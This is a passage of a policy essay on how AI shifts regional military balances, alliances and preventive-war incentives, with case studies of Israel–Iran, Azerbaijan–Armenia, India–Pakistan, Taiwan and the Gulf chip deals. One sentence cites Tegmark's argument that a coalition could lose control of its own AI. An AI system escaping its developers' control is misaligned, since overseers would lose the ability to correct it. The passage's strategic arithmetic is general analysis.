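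AI might weaken one part of this theory, because malicious code crosses the Pacific as easily as a land border, so a distant state could damage a country it had no hope of invading. Distance still protects territory, because an invader has to transport and feed the soldiers who occupy it. AI could therefore make interference between regions more common without making world conquest practical.

The historical record does not clearly favor any of the three systems. The bipolar period is the best in Monteiro's figures, but it included the Cuban missile crisis, which with slightly worse luck could have made it the worst. Wohlforth writes in *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* (2014) that most scholars long ago stopped looking for a simple causal link between the distribution of power and war. For AI, the number of leaders probably matters less than whether their positions are settled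 and visible. A single leader whose rivals are catching up in secret could be more dangerous than three leaders whose strength everyone knows.

### Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie on severe asymmetry

In *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) see the balance of power as humanity's long effort to keep any one state from gaining absolute control over the rest. They expect countries to maintain some stability based on shared norms as long as people still make the decisions and AI only advises them.

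Kissinger and his co-authors worry about unequal adoption of AI. They write that the balance among states has held partly because of "the inherent equality of the players." If some states adopted the most advanced AI much more readily than others, the world would become "far less predictable", and societies might collapse from within while wars multiplied between them. Gilpin, by contrast, thinks a clear hierarchy is stable. The two views are closer than they look, because Kissinger and his co-authors are describing an intermediate order, in which some states have jumped ahead and nobody has adjusted yet.

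*War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* also describes an "existential security dilemma". Whoever obtained superintelligence might first want to make sure nobody else did, and each side would assume that its rival was thinking the same way. Governments and companies might stop publishing research, or publish misleading work, to hide their progress. Such silence can itself reveal a secret program, as it did in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission and rightly concluded that the Americans were developing an atomic bomb.

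Kissinger and his co-authors point out that a larger model does not always beat smaller ones. They suggest that specialised systems might work like a drone swarm against an aircraft carrier, which cannot sink the ship but can neutralise it. A lead in one kind of AI may give little advantage in another, and one breakthrough could reverse the rankings. A regional power might therefore need only a few good specialised systems to frustrate a global leader.

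The essay describes several possible outcomes, including a permanent hegemony, a new balance among AI-equipped states, rule by alliances of companies, and a world of religious groups with their own AI. It also describes machines that avoid war by calculating careful transfers of territory. It does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is or identify which distribution of AI would be the most peaceful. The equality it describes among states was mostly legal. Belgium and the British Empire were both sovereign states in 1900, but they were not equally strong.

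Gardels reports in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* that an earlier book by Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher proposed that the major AI powers block "aspiring acquirers" from using the technology for unacceptably destructive purposes, through diplomacy backed by the threat of force. This policy could itself cause fighting, because it would give global leaders who adopted it a standing reason to attack an ambitious regional one.

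### Why a regional lead is easier to use

A state with regional AI superiority may be able to do more with it than a global leader can, beginning with the advantage of short distances. AI can find targets, but something still has to hit them. The number a force can strike in a day is the smaller of two quantities:

min(T, n × s × h),

where T is the number of targets it finds, n its aircraft, s the flights each can make in a day and h the targets hit per flight. Suppose a jet cruises at 800 kilometres an hour and spends four hours on the ground between flights. It could make at most five flights a day against targets 300 kilometres away, but only three against targets 1,600 kilometres away. If each flight hits two targets, 100 such jets could strike 1,000 nearby targets a day or 600 distant ones. Now suppose AI doubles the number of targets found from 600 to 1,200. The force fighting nearby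 strikes 400 more each day, while the one fighting far away gains nothing.

Nuclear weapons are also less of an obstacle at the regional level. Only nine states have them, and most regional powers have several neighbours without them. A global leader's most serious rival, however, is almost certain to be nuclear-armed, because a state without such weapons would struggle to compete globally.

A regional power may also have watched the same roads, bases and telephone networks for decades, which gives its AI systems more data to learn from and its analysts a better sense of when the systems are wrong. The Washington Institute's *Technology, War, and the Limits of Innovation Power in the Middle East* finds that Israel's technological edge has worked best in short campaigns that followed years of intelligence work. Its examples include the destruction of Egypt's air force in 1967 and of a secret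 Syrian reactor in 2007.

Short distances also let a country retaliate against its neighbour with rockets and drones that have far too little range to reach a distant superpower, and the two countries will still be neighbours when the war ends.

### Suppliers, patrons and imitators

A regional leader usually depends on foreign suppliers for its chips, and often for its models and cloud services. Those suppliers can cut it off, as Microsoft did to part of Israel's defence ministry in 2025. But a cutoff takes effect slowly against a state that already has chips and downloaded models, and it gives the state a reason to make its own. The Jerusalem Post credits Israel's arms industry partly to embargoes, first by Britain and the United States and then by France in the 1960s. Israel is now one of the world's five largest arms exporters.

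Outside patrons can act faster. In June 1967 the Israeli air force destroyed those of Egypt, Syria and Jordan in a single day. Six years later Egypt and Syria had Soviet-built anti-aircraft missiles, and Quillette's *From Terror Tunnels to Suicide Drones* (2024) recalls that many commentators concluded these had "bent the wings" of the Israeli air force. Egypt and Syria had not caught up technologically, but the Soviet Union was willing to supply them with technology at its own level.

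Neighbours also imitate cheaply. The Washington Institute describes drones that Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese militia, began flying at Israeli forces in 2026. Its members built them from Chinese parts for a few hundred dollars each and steered them through fibre-optic cables, so they gave off no radio signal for Israel to jam. A workshop could make thousands of them, whereas the drones Israel smuggled into Iran had taken months of secret preparation and could surprise the enemy only once.

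*Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, takes the opposite view, that the side that innovates and adapts first gains an often insurmountable edge. It gives the example of the British tank of the First World War, but Britain first used tanks in September 1916 and needed two more years and many allies to win. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Beyond Missile Deterrence* (2026) seems more accurate in concluding that AI gives advanced states in the Middle East clear operational advantages and also opens opportunities for weaker ones.

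### Israel and Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, starting a 12-day war. Gity (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Iran War Established a New Standard*, calls AI "indispensable" to the campaign and says it let the air force hit thousands of valuable targets. An Israeli intelligence officer described a narrower role, in which AI helped Israelis sift quickly through the mass of data they had collected (Associated Press report, carried by Euronews, 2025).

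Other factors mattered at least as much in Israel's attack on Iran. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) calls the operation Israel's most complex and ambitious air offensive ever, and credits the air force, military intelligence and the spy agency Mossad. ProPublica reports that truck drivers smuggled tons of equipment into Iran without knowing what they were carrying. Drones hidden near Tehran attacked the country's air defences, which Israeli raids the previous October had shown were already weak, according to an analyst quoted in *Smuggling drones into Iran*. Israel also needed its patron, the United States. It had no bomb that could reach the deeply buried enrichment plant at Fordow, so American B-2 bombers attacked the plant on 22 June.

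Israel would probably have won control of the air without AI. In 1967 it destroyed three air forces in a day with paper maps and careful timing. AI seems to have let a small staff find more targets more quickly in a country 1,000 kilometres away.

AI had a larger role when the United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to pick urgent targets and help choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. An official told Ynetnews that an Israeli system named Tashan located missile launchers immediately after they fired.

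The opening strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The planners used Anthropic's Claude and CIA intelligence to time it to a meeting of senior officials, according to newspaper reports summarised in The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic's Claude and CIA Intelligence* (2026). Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the wider campaign against Iran's leaders relied on recruited insiders and on hacked street cameras and payment systems, and that a new AI platform searched the resulting data. The platform depended on data that spies and hackers had spent years collecting.

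None of this produced a victory. By July the American commander was reporting that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. In late November O'Connor found that Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Although Israel had the strongest regional position in AI and was fighting beside the global leader, the United States, Iran kept enough cheap missiles and drones to go on fighting. Neither Israel nor the United States was prepared to occupy a country of about 90 million people.

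### Azerbaijan and Armenia, 2020

Azerbaijan's war of 2020 ended much more decisively. In 44 days, Azerbaijan recovered most of the land it had lost to Armenian forces in the 1990s in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. Little of this success was due to AI, although videos of Azerbaijani drones destroying tanks made the war famous as a glimpse of robotic combat. Pilots on the ground flew the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 by remote control. The Israeli-made Harop, which circles over an area and then dives on a target, was more automated, but its guidance was simple and used nothing like today's AI models.

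Most of Azerbaijan's advantage was conventional. Oil and gas income had let it outspend Armenia on weapons for years, Turkey gave it advice and support, and many Armenian air defences were old Soviet systems that struggled to detect small drones. Infantry climbed through wooded hills to take Shusha, the town whose capture decided the war. Azerbaijan was not an AI leader, which suggests that a state can buy a usable regional advantage.

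The case also shows how much depends on patrons. Russia had promised to defend Armenia but said the promise did not cover Nagorno-Karabakh, which is legally part of Azerbaijan. It stepped in only to broker the ceasefire and send peacekeepers. Canada suspended exports of the camera systems used on Turkey's drones during the fighting, too late to affect the result, and Turkey later made its own. In September 2023, while Russia was preoccupied with the war in Ukraine, Azerbaijan took the rest of the territory in about a day.

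### India and Pakistan, 2025

India has a far larger economy and technology industry than Pakistan, so it should have had the advantage when the two countries fought in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan. The two air forces fought at long range, both sides sent large numbers of drones across the border, and India hit several Pakistani air bases with missiles. The fighting stopped after four days.

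Ordinary weapons explain most of what happened. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian jets with Chinese-made fighters and missiles, and India later admitted losing some aircraft without saying how many. Indian officers have credited AI software with helping combine intelligence, but there is little public evidence that it changed the outcome. China, which supplies most of Pakistan's imported arms, offset much of India's technological advantage. An Indian general said China had also given Pakistan live information about Indian positions, but Pakistan denied this.

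Both countries also had nuclear weapons, which gave them a strong reason to stop fighting early. India could punish Pakistan but could not try to conquer it, and better AI would not have changed that. The three conditions that make a regional lead usable are short distances, familiar ground and a rival without nuclear weapons, and India had only the first two.

### The Taiwan Strait

There has been no war over Taiwan, so nobody knows what AI would contribute to one. Foreign Affairs says China might seek leverage in the Taiwan Strait if American technology controls left it with few other options. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, while the American bases on Guam are about 2,700 kilometres away. By the arithmetic above, Chinese forces would gain more from each extra target their AI found than American forces flying from Guam would.

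China would also face an opponent without nuclear weapons, on ground it has studied for decades. But the United States, which has nuclear weapons and is ahead in AI models, might defend Taiwan, and its bases in Japan are much closer to the island than Guam is. Because the United States has not said whether it would fight, Chinese leaders can't know whether their regional superiority would matter.

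Conventional weapons would probably decide an invasion of Taiwan. China would have to carry an army across open water and land it on a coast with few good beaches while its ships were under attack from mines, missiles and drones. AI could help China find mobile missile launchers, and it could help Taiwan's drones find ships after jamming had cut them off from their operators. Ships are slow, expensive and hard to hide, so equal progress in AI on both sides might favour the defender. A Chinese lead in tracking ships would be more useful in a blockade, which would also require less of China's army.

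### A regional leader two years ahead

A hypothetical country, R, is a year behind the world leader in AI but two years ahead of everyone else in its region. Of its three neighbours, one has nuclear weapons, one has a powerful patron, and one has neither.

R's lead must come mainly from things that are harder to copy than models, such as trained officers, a network of sensors, and years of labelled pictures of its neighbours' bases. Its neighbours can download open-weight models that are better than R's own, since these are only about seven months behind the frontier.

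The neighbour with the patron would ask for help, and the help could provoke the war it was meant to prevent. Suppose the patron offers its best systems and the neighbour needs a year to learn to use them. R's chance of winning a war is 0.7 now and will then fall permanently to 0.5, so R is the declining state even though it is still ahead. In the earlier model of preventive war, suppose each side loses 0.1 by fighting and each year is worth 0.9 of the one before. Fighting now is then worth 0.60 a year to R and waiting is worth at most 0.46, so R attacks.

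If R's chance fell by 0.04 a year over five years instead, peace would be possible, though the neighbour would have to concede 96 per cent of the disputed prize in the first year. If the patron is willing to take risks, it could do better by stationing its own forces in the country before the training began. This would cut R's chance of winning to 0.5 at once, and R would then gain nothing by attacking sooner rather than later. R might still attack if it learned of the plan before the troops arrived, so the patron would want to move them quickly and announce the training afterwards.

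The nuclear neighbour would have little fear of conquest. It would worry more about losing a border post or a stretch of river, and might threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier in a crisis or keep some ready to fire at short notice. These steps would force R to keep its demands small, as Pakistan did at Kargil, and would also make an accident more likely.

The third neighbour would be in the most danger, and would probably start by giving way on minor disputes. It could look for a patron of its own, or join the other two against R. It would also buy or copy cheap weapons, as Hezbollah did, since a few thousand fibre-optic drones would inflict heavy losses on an occupying army even if they could not stop an invasion. If it secretly began work on a nuclear bomb, R would have the same reason to attack that Israel had when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor.

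A distant global leader might sell R more chips in return for its loyalty, or cut off the supply to stop it from dominating the region. A cut-off would also limit the time R had to use its lead, which would shrink as its existing chips became outdated. R's best chance of a successful war would be against the third neighbour in the first year or two, before either the drones or a patron arrived. R's software would help most in the opening days, when there were bases and headquarters to find, and least in the years of occupation that followed.

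## How an AI lead makes and breaks alliances

Each of R's three neighbours would have to decide which side to take. A state balances if it joins others against a strong or threatening state, and bandwagons if it joins that state. Many governments prefer hedging, which means keeping ties with both sides. Political scientists studied these choices long before AI, and their work gives some idea of when an AI lead would win a state allies and when it would unite others against it.

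### Walt's four sources of threat

Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, and that power (total resources such as population and industry) is only one part of a threat. The other parts are how near a state is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This explains why Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States after 1945, even though the United States was far richer than the Soviet Union. Soviet armies were closer, and their conduct in Eastern Europe made Moscow seem more aggressive. In Middle Eastern alliances from 1955 to 1979, Walt found that states balanced against threatening states much more often than they bandwagoned, or sided with them. He expected bandwagoning mainly from weak states that had a powerful neighbour and no ally able to help.

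A neighbour that gained AI superiority would not immediately have more people or factories, since the economic benefits of AI take years to spread. Its distance would not change either, although its hackers could reach places its army could not. Its ability to attack might rise quickly, but outsiders would struggle to judge by how much, or whether software that finds missile launchers was meant for defence. They would have to rely heavily on their view of its intentions, which depends mostly on its past behaviour.

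The Gulf states' relations with Israel fit this account. In 2020 the United Arab Emirates established diplomatic relations with Israel, which has the most technologically advanced army in the region, partly because both governments worried more about Iran than about each other. On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha, Qatar. Eight days later Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan had been negotiating since well before the strike, so the strike did not cause the pact. But it gave the Gulf monarchies a new reason to fear Israel, even though Israel's AI had not improved.

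Randall Schweller objected in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that Walt looked mainly at states that felt threatened. States that feel safe, or that want something, often join the stronger side for what they can get. This matters for AI because the leader has a lot to offer.

### What a supplier can give and take away

Arms suppliers have often punished allies by withholding weapons. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying Russian air defences, though Turkey stayed in NATO. An AI supplier can help or punish an ally much faster. An air force needs years to receive a new fighter and train its pilots. A ministry can start using an AI model over the internet within days, though its officers may take longer to use it well, and the supplier can end that access in minutes.

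The supplier's control depends on what it shares. An ally that owns its chips can keep using them for years after a cut-off, but will gradually fall behind. It can also keep a downloaded model indefinitely, but without updates. If the model runs in the supplier's cloud, the ally may lose access immediately, as happened to part of Israel's defence ministry when Microsoft withdrew services in 2025. American companies mostly sell hosted access to their best models, while many Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. China therefore gains less leverage over each user. A cautious government could also run a Chinese model on American chips.

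Dependence can also build up without any threat. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* argues that a country that builds on American chips, cloud platforms and models takes on switching costs that last for decades. This may be true of data centres and chips, but it's less clear for models, which a company can often replace by changing a few lines of code.

Suppose an ally has a 0.6 chance of winning a war with borrowed AI, 0.4 with weaker AI of its own, and 0.2 if it relies on borrowed AI and then loses it. If the supplier cuts it off with probability *q*, borrowing gives an average chance of

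0.6(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.6 − 0.4q.

Borrowing is better as long as q, the chance that the supplier cuts off its ally, is below one half. But a supplier is most likely to do this when the two disagree about a war, so q should be the chance of a cut-off during a war, which may be much higher than in an ordinary year.

A cut-off can also tempt the ally's enemy to attack, and a brief suspension meant as a warning to the ally could be more dangerous than a permanent break. When the ally loses its AI, the enemy's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose the enemy expects access to return after a year, war reduces its payoff by 0.1, and it values each year at 0.9 of the one before. In the earlier model of preventive war, fighting now is worth 0.70 to the enemy and waiting is worth at most 0.37, so it attacks. If the cut-off is permanent, waiting can be worth up to 0.73, so the ally could still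 avoid war by making very large concessions.

In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to push it towards peace talks. During that week Russian troops retook much of the land Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. They had already been advancing there, so it is hard to say how much the pause helped them.

### Abandonment and entrapment in the Gulf

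In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), Glenn Snyder described two fears that every ally must weigh. One is abandonment, when a partner leaves the alliance or fails to help. The other is entrapment, when a partner's quarrel drags a state into a war it does not want. Reducing one fear usually increases the other. A state that ties itself closely to its patron is less likely to be alone in a crisis but more likely to be drawn into the patron's wars. It also has less say in the alliance the more it depends on the patron.

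In May 2025 the UAE signed an AI framework with the United States, and the two countries' presidents attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Emirati state-backed AI company, was to lead the project. Washington had previously restricted chip sales to the UAE because of its links with China, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

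The chips came slowly. Some American officials thought the agreement's security conditions were too vague, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), and most of the chips were to belong to American cloud companies, with only a fifth for G42. In November 2025 the United States approved 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for G42 and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that this was enough for one 100-megawatt data centre in each country, each with 2 per cent of the capacity planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, but by July 2026 it had received only a first batch.

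Washington then relented, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), a press release of 10 July, announced that the Emirati government and certain companies could import AI chips without a licence. The change also made many military and dual-use goods easier to buy. The press release justified it by citing the UAE's defence partnership and its support for the American war on Iran. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) points out that no other state in the Middle East, including Israel, has this status.

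Analysts disagree about how much control the United States gave up. Just Security describes the new access as nearly unfettered and notes that the UAE made no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. But Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that a chip shipment still needs a licence unless every final recipient and user is on an American list. Washington could presumably threaten to remove a company from the list in the next disagreement, though it has less power over chips that have already arrived.

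The UAE's other problem was Iran. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target and showed on a map that it lies next to Al Dhafra Air Base, which American aircraft use. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Emirati planners now want to replace the single ten-square-mile site with smaller ones across the country. They have discussed underground halls, air defences and rooms inside mountains for the most sensitive military work. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan.

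According to Just Security, the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre before the war, slightly less than the United States. If the danger of war causes a six-month delay, raises construction costs by 10 per cent and adds war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment each year, Just Security estimates that a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

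AI is only partly to blame for this. Iran attacked Gulf states that hosted American forces, which were there decades before the data centres. Hosting American AI gave Iran another valuable target in a country it already had reasons to hit. Some people had hoped that American companies' investments would oblige Washington to protect the Gulf. The United States had forces there regardless, but they did not stop Iran from hitting Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in July.

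Saudi Arabia is following a similar path with fewer privileges. In October 2026, Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, so most of the new capacity will be in Saudi Arabia but serve a foreign company.

The Gulf agreements add supply arrangements to older defence partnerships. Neither side has promised to fight for the other in return for chips. Gulf investors have also kept other options open. Just Security notes that MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor, has put more money into a Paris data centre anchored by the French AI company Mistral.

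### Pax Silica

The largest American-led grouping is Pax Silica, which began on 12 December 2025. Its founders were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE were the first to join after them (Hudson Institute, *Pax Silica*, 2026). The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the European Union in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August, the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on access to AI (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026).

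Members of the American-led Pax Silica initiative want to depend less on vulnerable suppliers of minerals, energy, chips and data centres. In the *Pax Silica Declaration* they call a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security", but they do not promise to defend each other. International Intrigue's *Behold Pax Silica* notes that Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, prefers to call the members aligned rather than allied. Israel joined three months after bombing Doha, and Qatar joined soon afterwards, which would be very strange in a military alliance. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips in American data centres, attended the launch only as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*.

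On 15 November 2026 the seven founders, India, Qatar and the UAE signed a further document, the San Francisco Declaration. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes it as an agreement to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour. The signatories proposed five working groups on matters such as AI adoption and technology security. They referred to economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers but did not name China.

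Pax Silica has produced many more signatures than results. For *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the small news site Bureaucracy Times read the American budget documents closely. It found that the State Department had announced a $250 million fund in March, but could not establish that the department had spent any of the money. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. The public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, and by mid-November the site could not confirm that anyone had won an award. The amounts are small in any case. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres, which is about 1,600 times the size of the fund.

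Pax Silica is therefore a declaration with the beginnings of a supply arrangement. It could still help deter an attack on Taiwan, because members that found other sources of magnets and minerals would have less to fear from a Chinese embargo and might support Taiwan more firmly. But if China expected its control of these materials to lose value within a few years, it would have a reason to use that control sooner.

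### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own AI organisation in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela among the members, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the official Chinese account, also names Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos.

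Unlike Pax Silica, the organisation is based on a treaty. The legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) explains that the agreement limits its work to civilian AI, such as training, common standards and open-source software, and opens membership to every state. Members can leave with a year's notice. The agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it. Two thirds of the members must attend for the council to decide anything, and if they cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can decide. Fourteen votes could therefore be enough if all 29 states become members, and two votes if only three do. In August, Magliveras could not predict when the other signatories would ratify.

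The World AI Cooperation Organisation's appeal is mostly political, since it is not a military alliance and has not so far been a source of chips. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises a Chinese research institute's view, which contrasts an open, inclusive Chinese approach with American export controls and exclusive blocs. That contrast flatters Beijing, but it will appeal to governments that American controls have kept from buying advanced chips. China is short of advanced chips itself, so for now it can share models and training much more easily than computing power.

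### Europe and the middle powers

Other countries would rather not depend on the United States or China for AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. But by Epoch AI's estimates, all countries outside the United States and China have only about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute, and American cloud companies run part of that.

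Canada and Germany have gone furthest in presenting themselves as a middle-power partnership. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, promoted the alliance at a conference in September, according to Hogg's *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (2026). His talks in Berlin six weeks later focused on "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to run important AI without foreign permission, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026). David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) that his country has chosen to build its own capacity and join coalitions on particular issues. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain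 to coordinate such efforts.

Avoiding dependence on American companies can mean depending on another country instead. In July 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere announced a partnership with the Saudi company Humain to build one of the region's largest dedicated AI infrastructure deployments, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure* (2026). Cohere would rely on Saudi Arabia for computing. If those data centres use Nvidia's chips, Washington could still interrupt the supply.

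One of the new European projects is an international centre for AI in defence, which Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden joined France to set up in November 2026. The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026) lists its aims as sharing good practice, anticipating advances in AI and developing practical solutions. The five countries are already NATO allies and must help each other if attacked, so the centre adds shared research to their existing alliance. The civilian partnerships are mostly declarations, apart from a few commercial supply deals.

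European governments are hedging as well. The EU wants its own AI, yet it joined Pax Silica, and its planned data centres will need American chips for years. A state that hedges usually gets somewhat worse technology than one that commits fully to the leader, but it can survive a dispute with its supplier. Hedging becomes more valuable as a supply cut-off becomes more likely, so a few sudden changes in American policy could persuade many governments to hedge more.

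### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition that, unlike these groupings, would aim at military dominance. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he suggested an "entente" of democracies, which he hoped could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. The entente would secure its chip supply, develop powerful AI quickly and deny rivals the chips and equipment they need to keep up. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would find it better to accept the same terms than to keep competing.

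The proposal assumes that AI will bring a large military advantage, that the coalition will reach it well before China does, that China will prefer the coalition's terms to war or sabotage, and that the democracies will keep their word once nobody can force them to. Amodei's company would profit from such a policy, though that does not show he is wrong. The argument for the proposal is strongest if someone is bound to gain military superiority from AI. In that case, it seems safer for a group of elected governments that check each other to hold it than for a single dictatorship to.

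The main objection is that the coalition would provoke the war it was meant to deter. It would look threatening in every respect by Walt's reasoning. It would combine the resources of the richest countries, station forces close to China in Japan and South Korea, and gain new means of attack, all with the declared aim of isolating its adversaries. Katzke and Futerman's warning about an American race to superintelligence also applies to a coalition.

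The model of preventive war shows what Amodei's offer would have to achieve. Suppose China has an even chance of winning now and none once the coalition is superior, and war costs it 0.1 of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.40 a year to China, while waiting is worth 0.10 if it gets nothing later. If the coalition promises benefits worth *s* each later year, China will wait only if

0.1 + 0.9s ≥ 0.4,

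so s must be at least a third of whatever the two sides are fighting over. New medicines and faster growth might easily be worth that much. China's difficulty would be believing that the benefits would continue, since the coalition could stop supplying them at any time. The UAE has the same worry about its chips, and it is a friend.

Nuclear weapons weaken the objection, at least for open war, because in the earlier model a costly enough war is never worth starting, however far a state expects to fall behind. China could still choose cyber sabotage, an arms build-up or closer military ties with Russia. Similarly, when NATO admitted West Germany in 1955, the Soviet Union formed the Warsaw Pact within days, but the two blocs never fought. However, NATO did not try to take away the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, and an alliance that seemed to be doing this with AI would be much more provocative.

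MIT physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, raised a different objection in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that the coalition would lose control of its own AI before using it against anyone. If he is right, it hardly matters whether the members are democracies.

So far no such coalition exists. Pax Silica includes Qatar and the UAE, which are not democracies, and has no military programme. The United States has also been loosening its controls on exports to the Gulf in return for general support, without asking for democratic reform.

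### Whether AI has changed who sides with whom

If a state left or joined an alliance, closed a foreign base or switched its main arms supplier mainly because of AI, that would be strong evidence that AI had changed its alignment. Signing a declaration on supply chains is much weaker evidence. The nine partners that signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States all had military ties with it long before the current competition in AI.

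| Partner | An earlier military tie with the United States |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | NATO, 1949 |
| Australia | ANZUS treaty, 1951 |
| Japan | Security treaty, 1951 |
| South Korea | Mutual defence treaty, 1953 |
| Israel | Major non-NATO ally, 1987 |
| Singapore | Agreement on use of military facilities, 1990 |
| Qatar | Defence cooperation agreement, 1992 |
| United Arab Emirates | Defence cooperation agreement, 1994 |
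| India | Defence framework, 2005 |

These ties differ a good deal in strength, but none began with AI. Russia and Pakistan were already close to China when they joined its AI organisation. Formal alliances have also been adding AI to their existing work. NATO bought a version of the Maven targeting system in 2025, and Australia, Britain and the United States work on military AI under AUKUS, their 2021 security pact.

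The UAE is the best candidate for a state whose alignment AI has changed. In late 2023 G42 said it would phase out Chinese equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. The prospect of American chips almost certainly influenced G42's decision. But American aircraft had been flying from Al Dhafra for years, and the UAE has kept its ties with Beijing, so it changed its technology supplier more than its allies. The American press release of July 2026 presents access to technology as a reward for help in a war, which suggests that the military cooperation came before the access.

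India has avoided formal alliances since independence and still relies heavily on Russian weapons, so its signature means more than Japan's. But it had already been moving closer to the United States for two decades, and did so faster after Chinese and Indian soldiers killed each other on their disputed border in 2020. Walt's theory explains this shift better than AI does, because China is nearby and powerful, and it holds land that India claims.

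Supply ties could grow into military ones. Ragas argues in *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* that the Philippines could use its place in Pax Silica to obtain deeper defence commitments. A country has more reason to protect a partner that supplies something vital. But the Philippines has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951, so deeper commitments would strengthen an existing alliance rather than create a new one.

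No state has left an alliance because of AI. American allies such as Canada and Germany have come closest by trying to rely less on American companies, but they remain in NATO. This record covers only a few years, during which AI has not given any state a decisive advantage, and governments usually take longer than that to change allies. If a neighbour suddenly gained AI superiority, or a supplier cut off access during a war, alliances would face a much more severe test than any so far.

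## When force against a rival's AI would be lawful or just

A state that can't find allies strong enough to offset a rival's AI might consider attacking the AI itself. Lawyers have written little about such an attack, but they have argued for decades about the similar question of whether a state may bomb a nuclear programme before it produces a weapon. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 revived the argument.

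### The Charter and the *Caroline*

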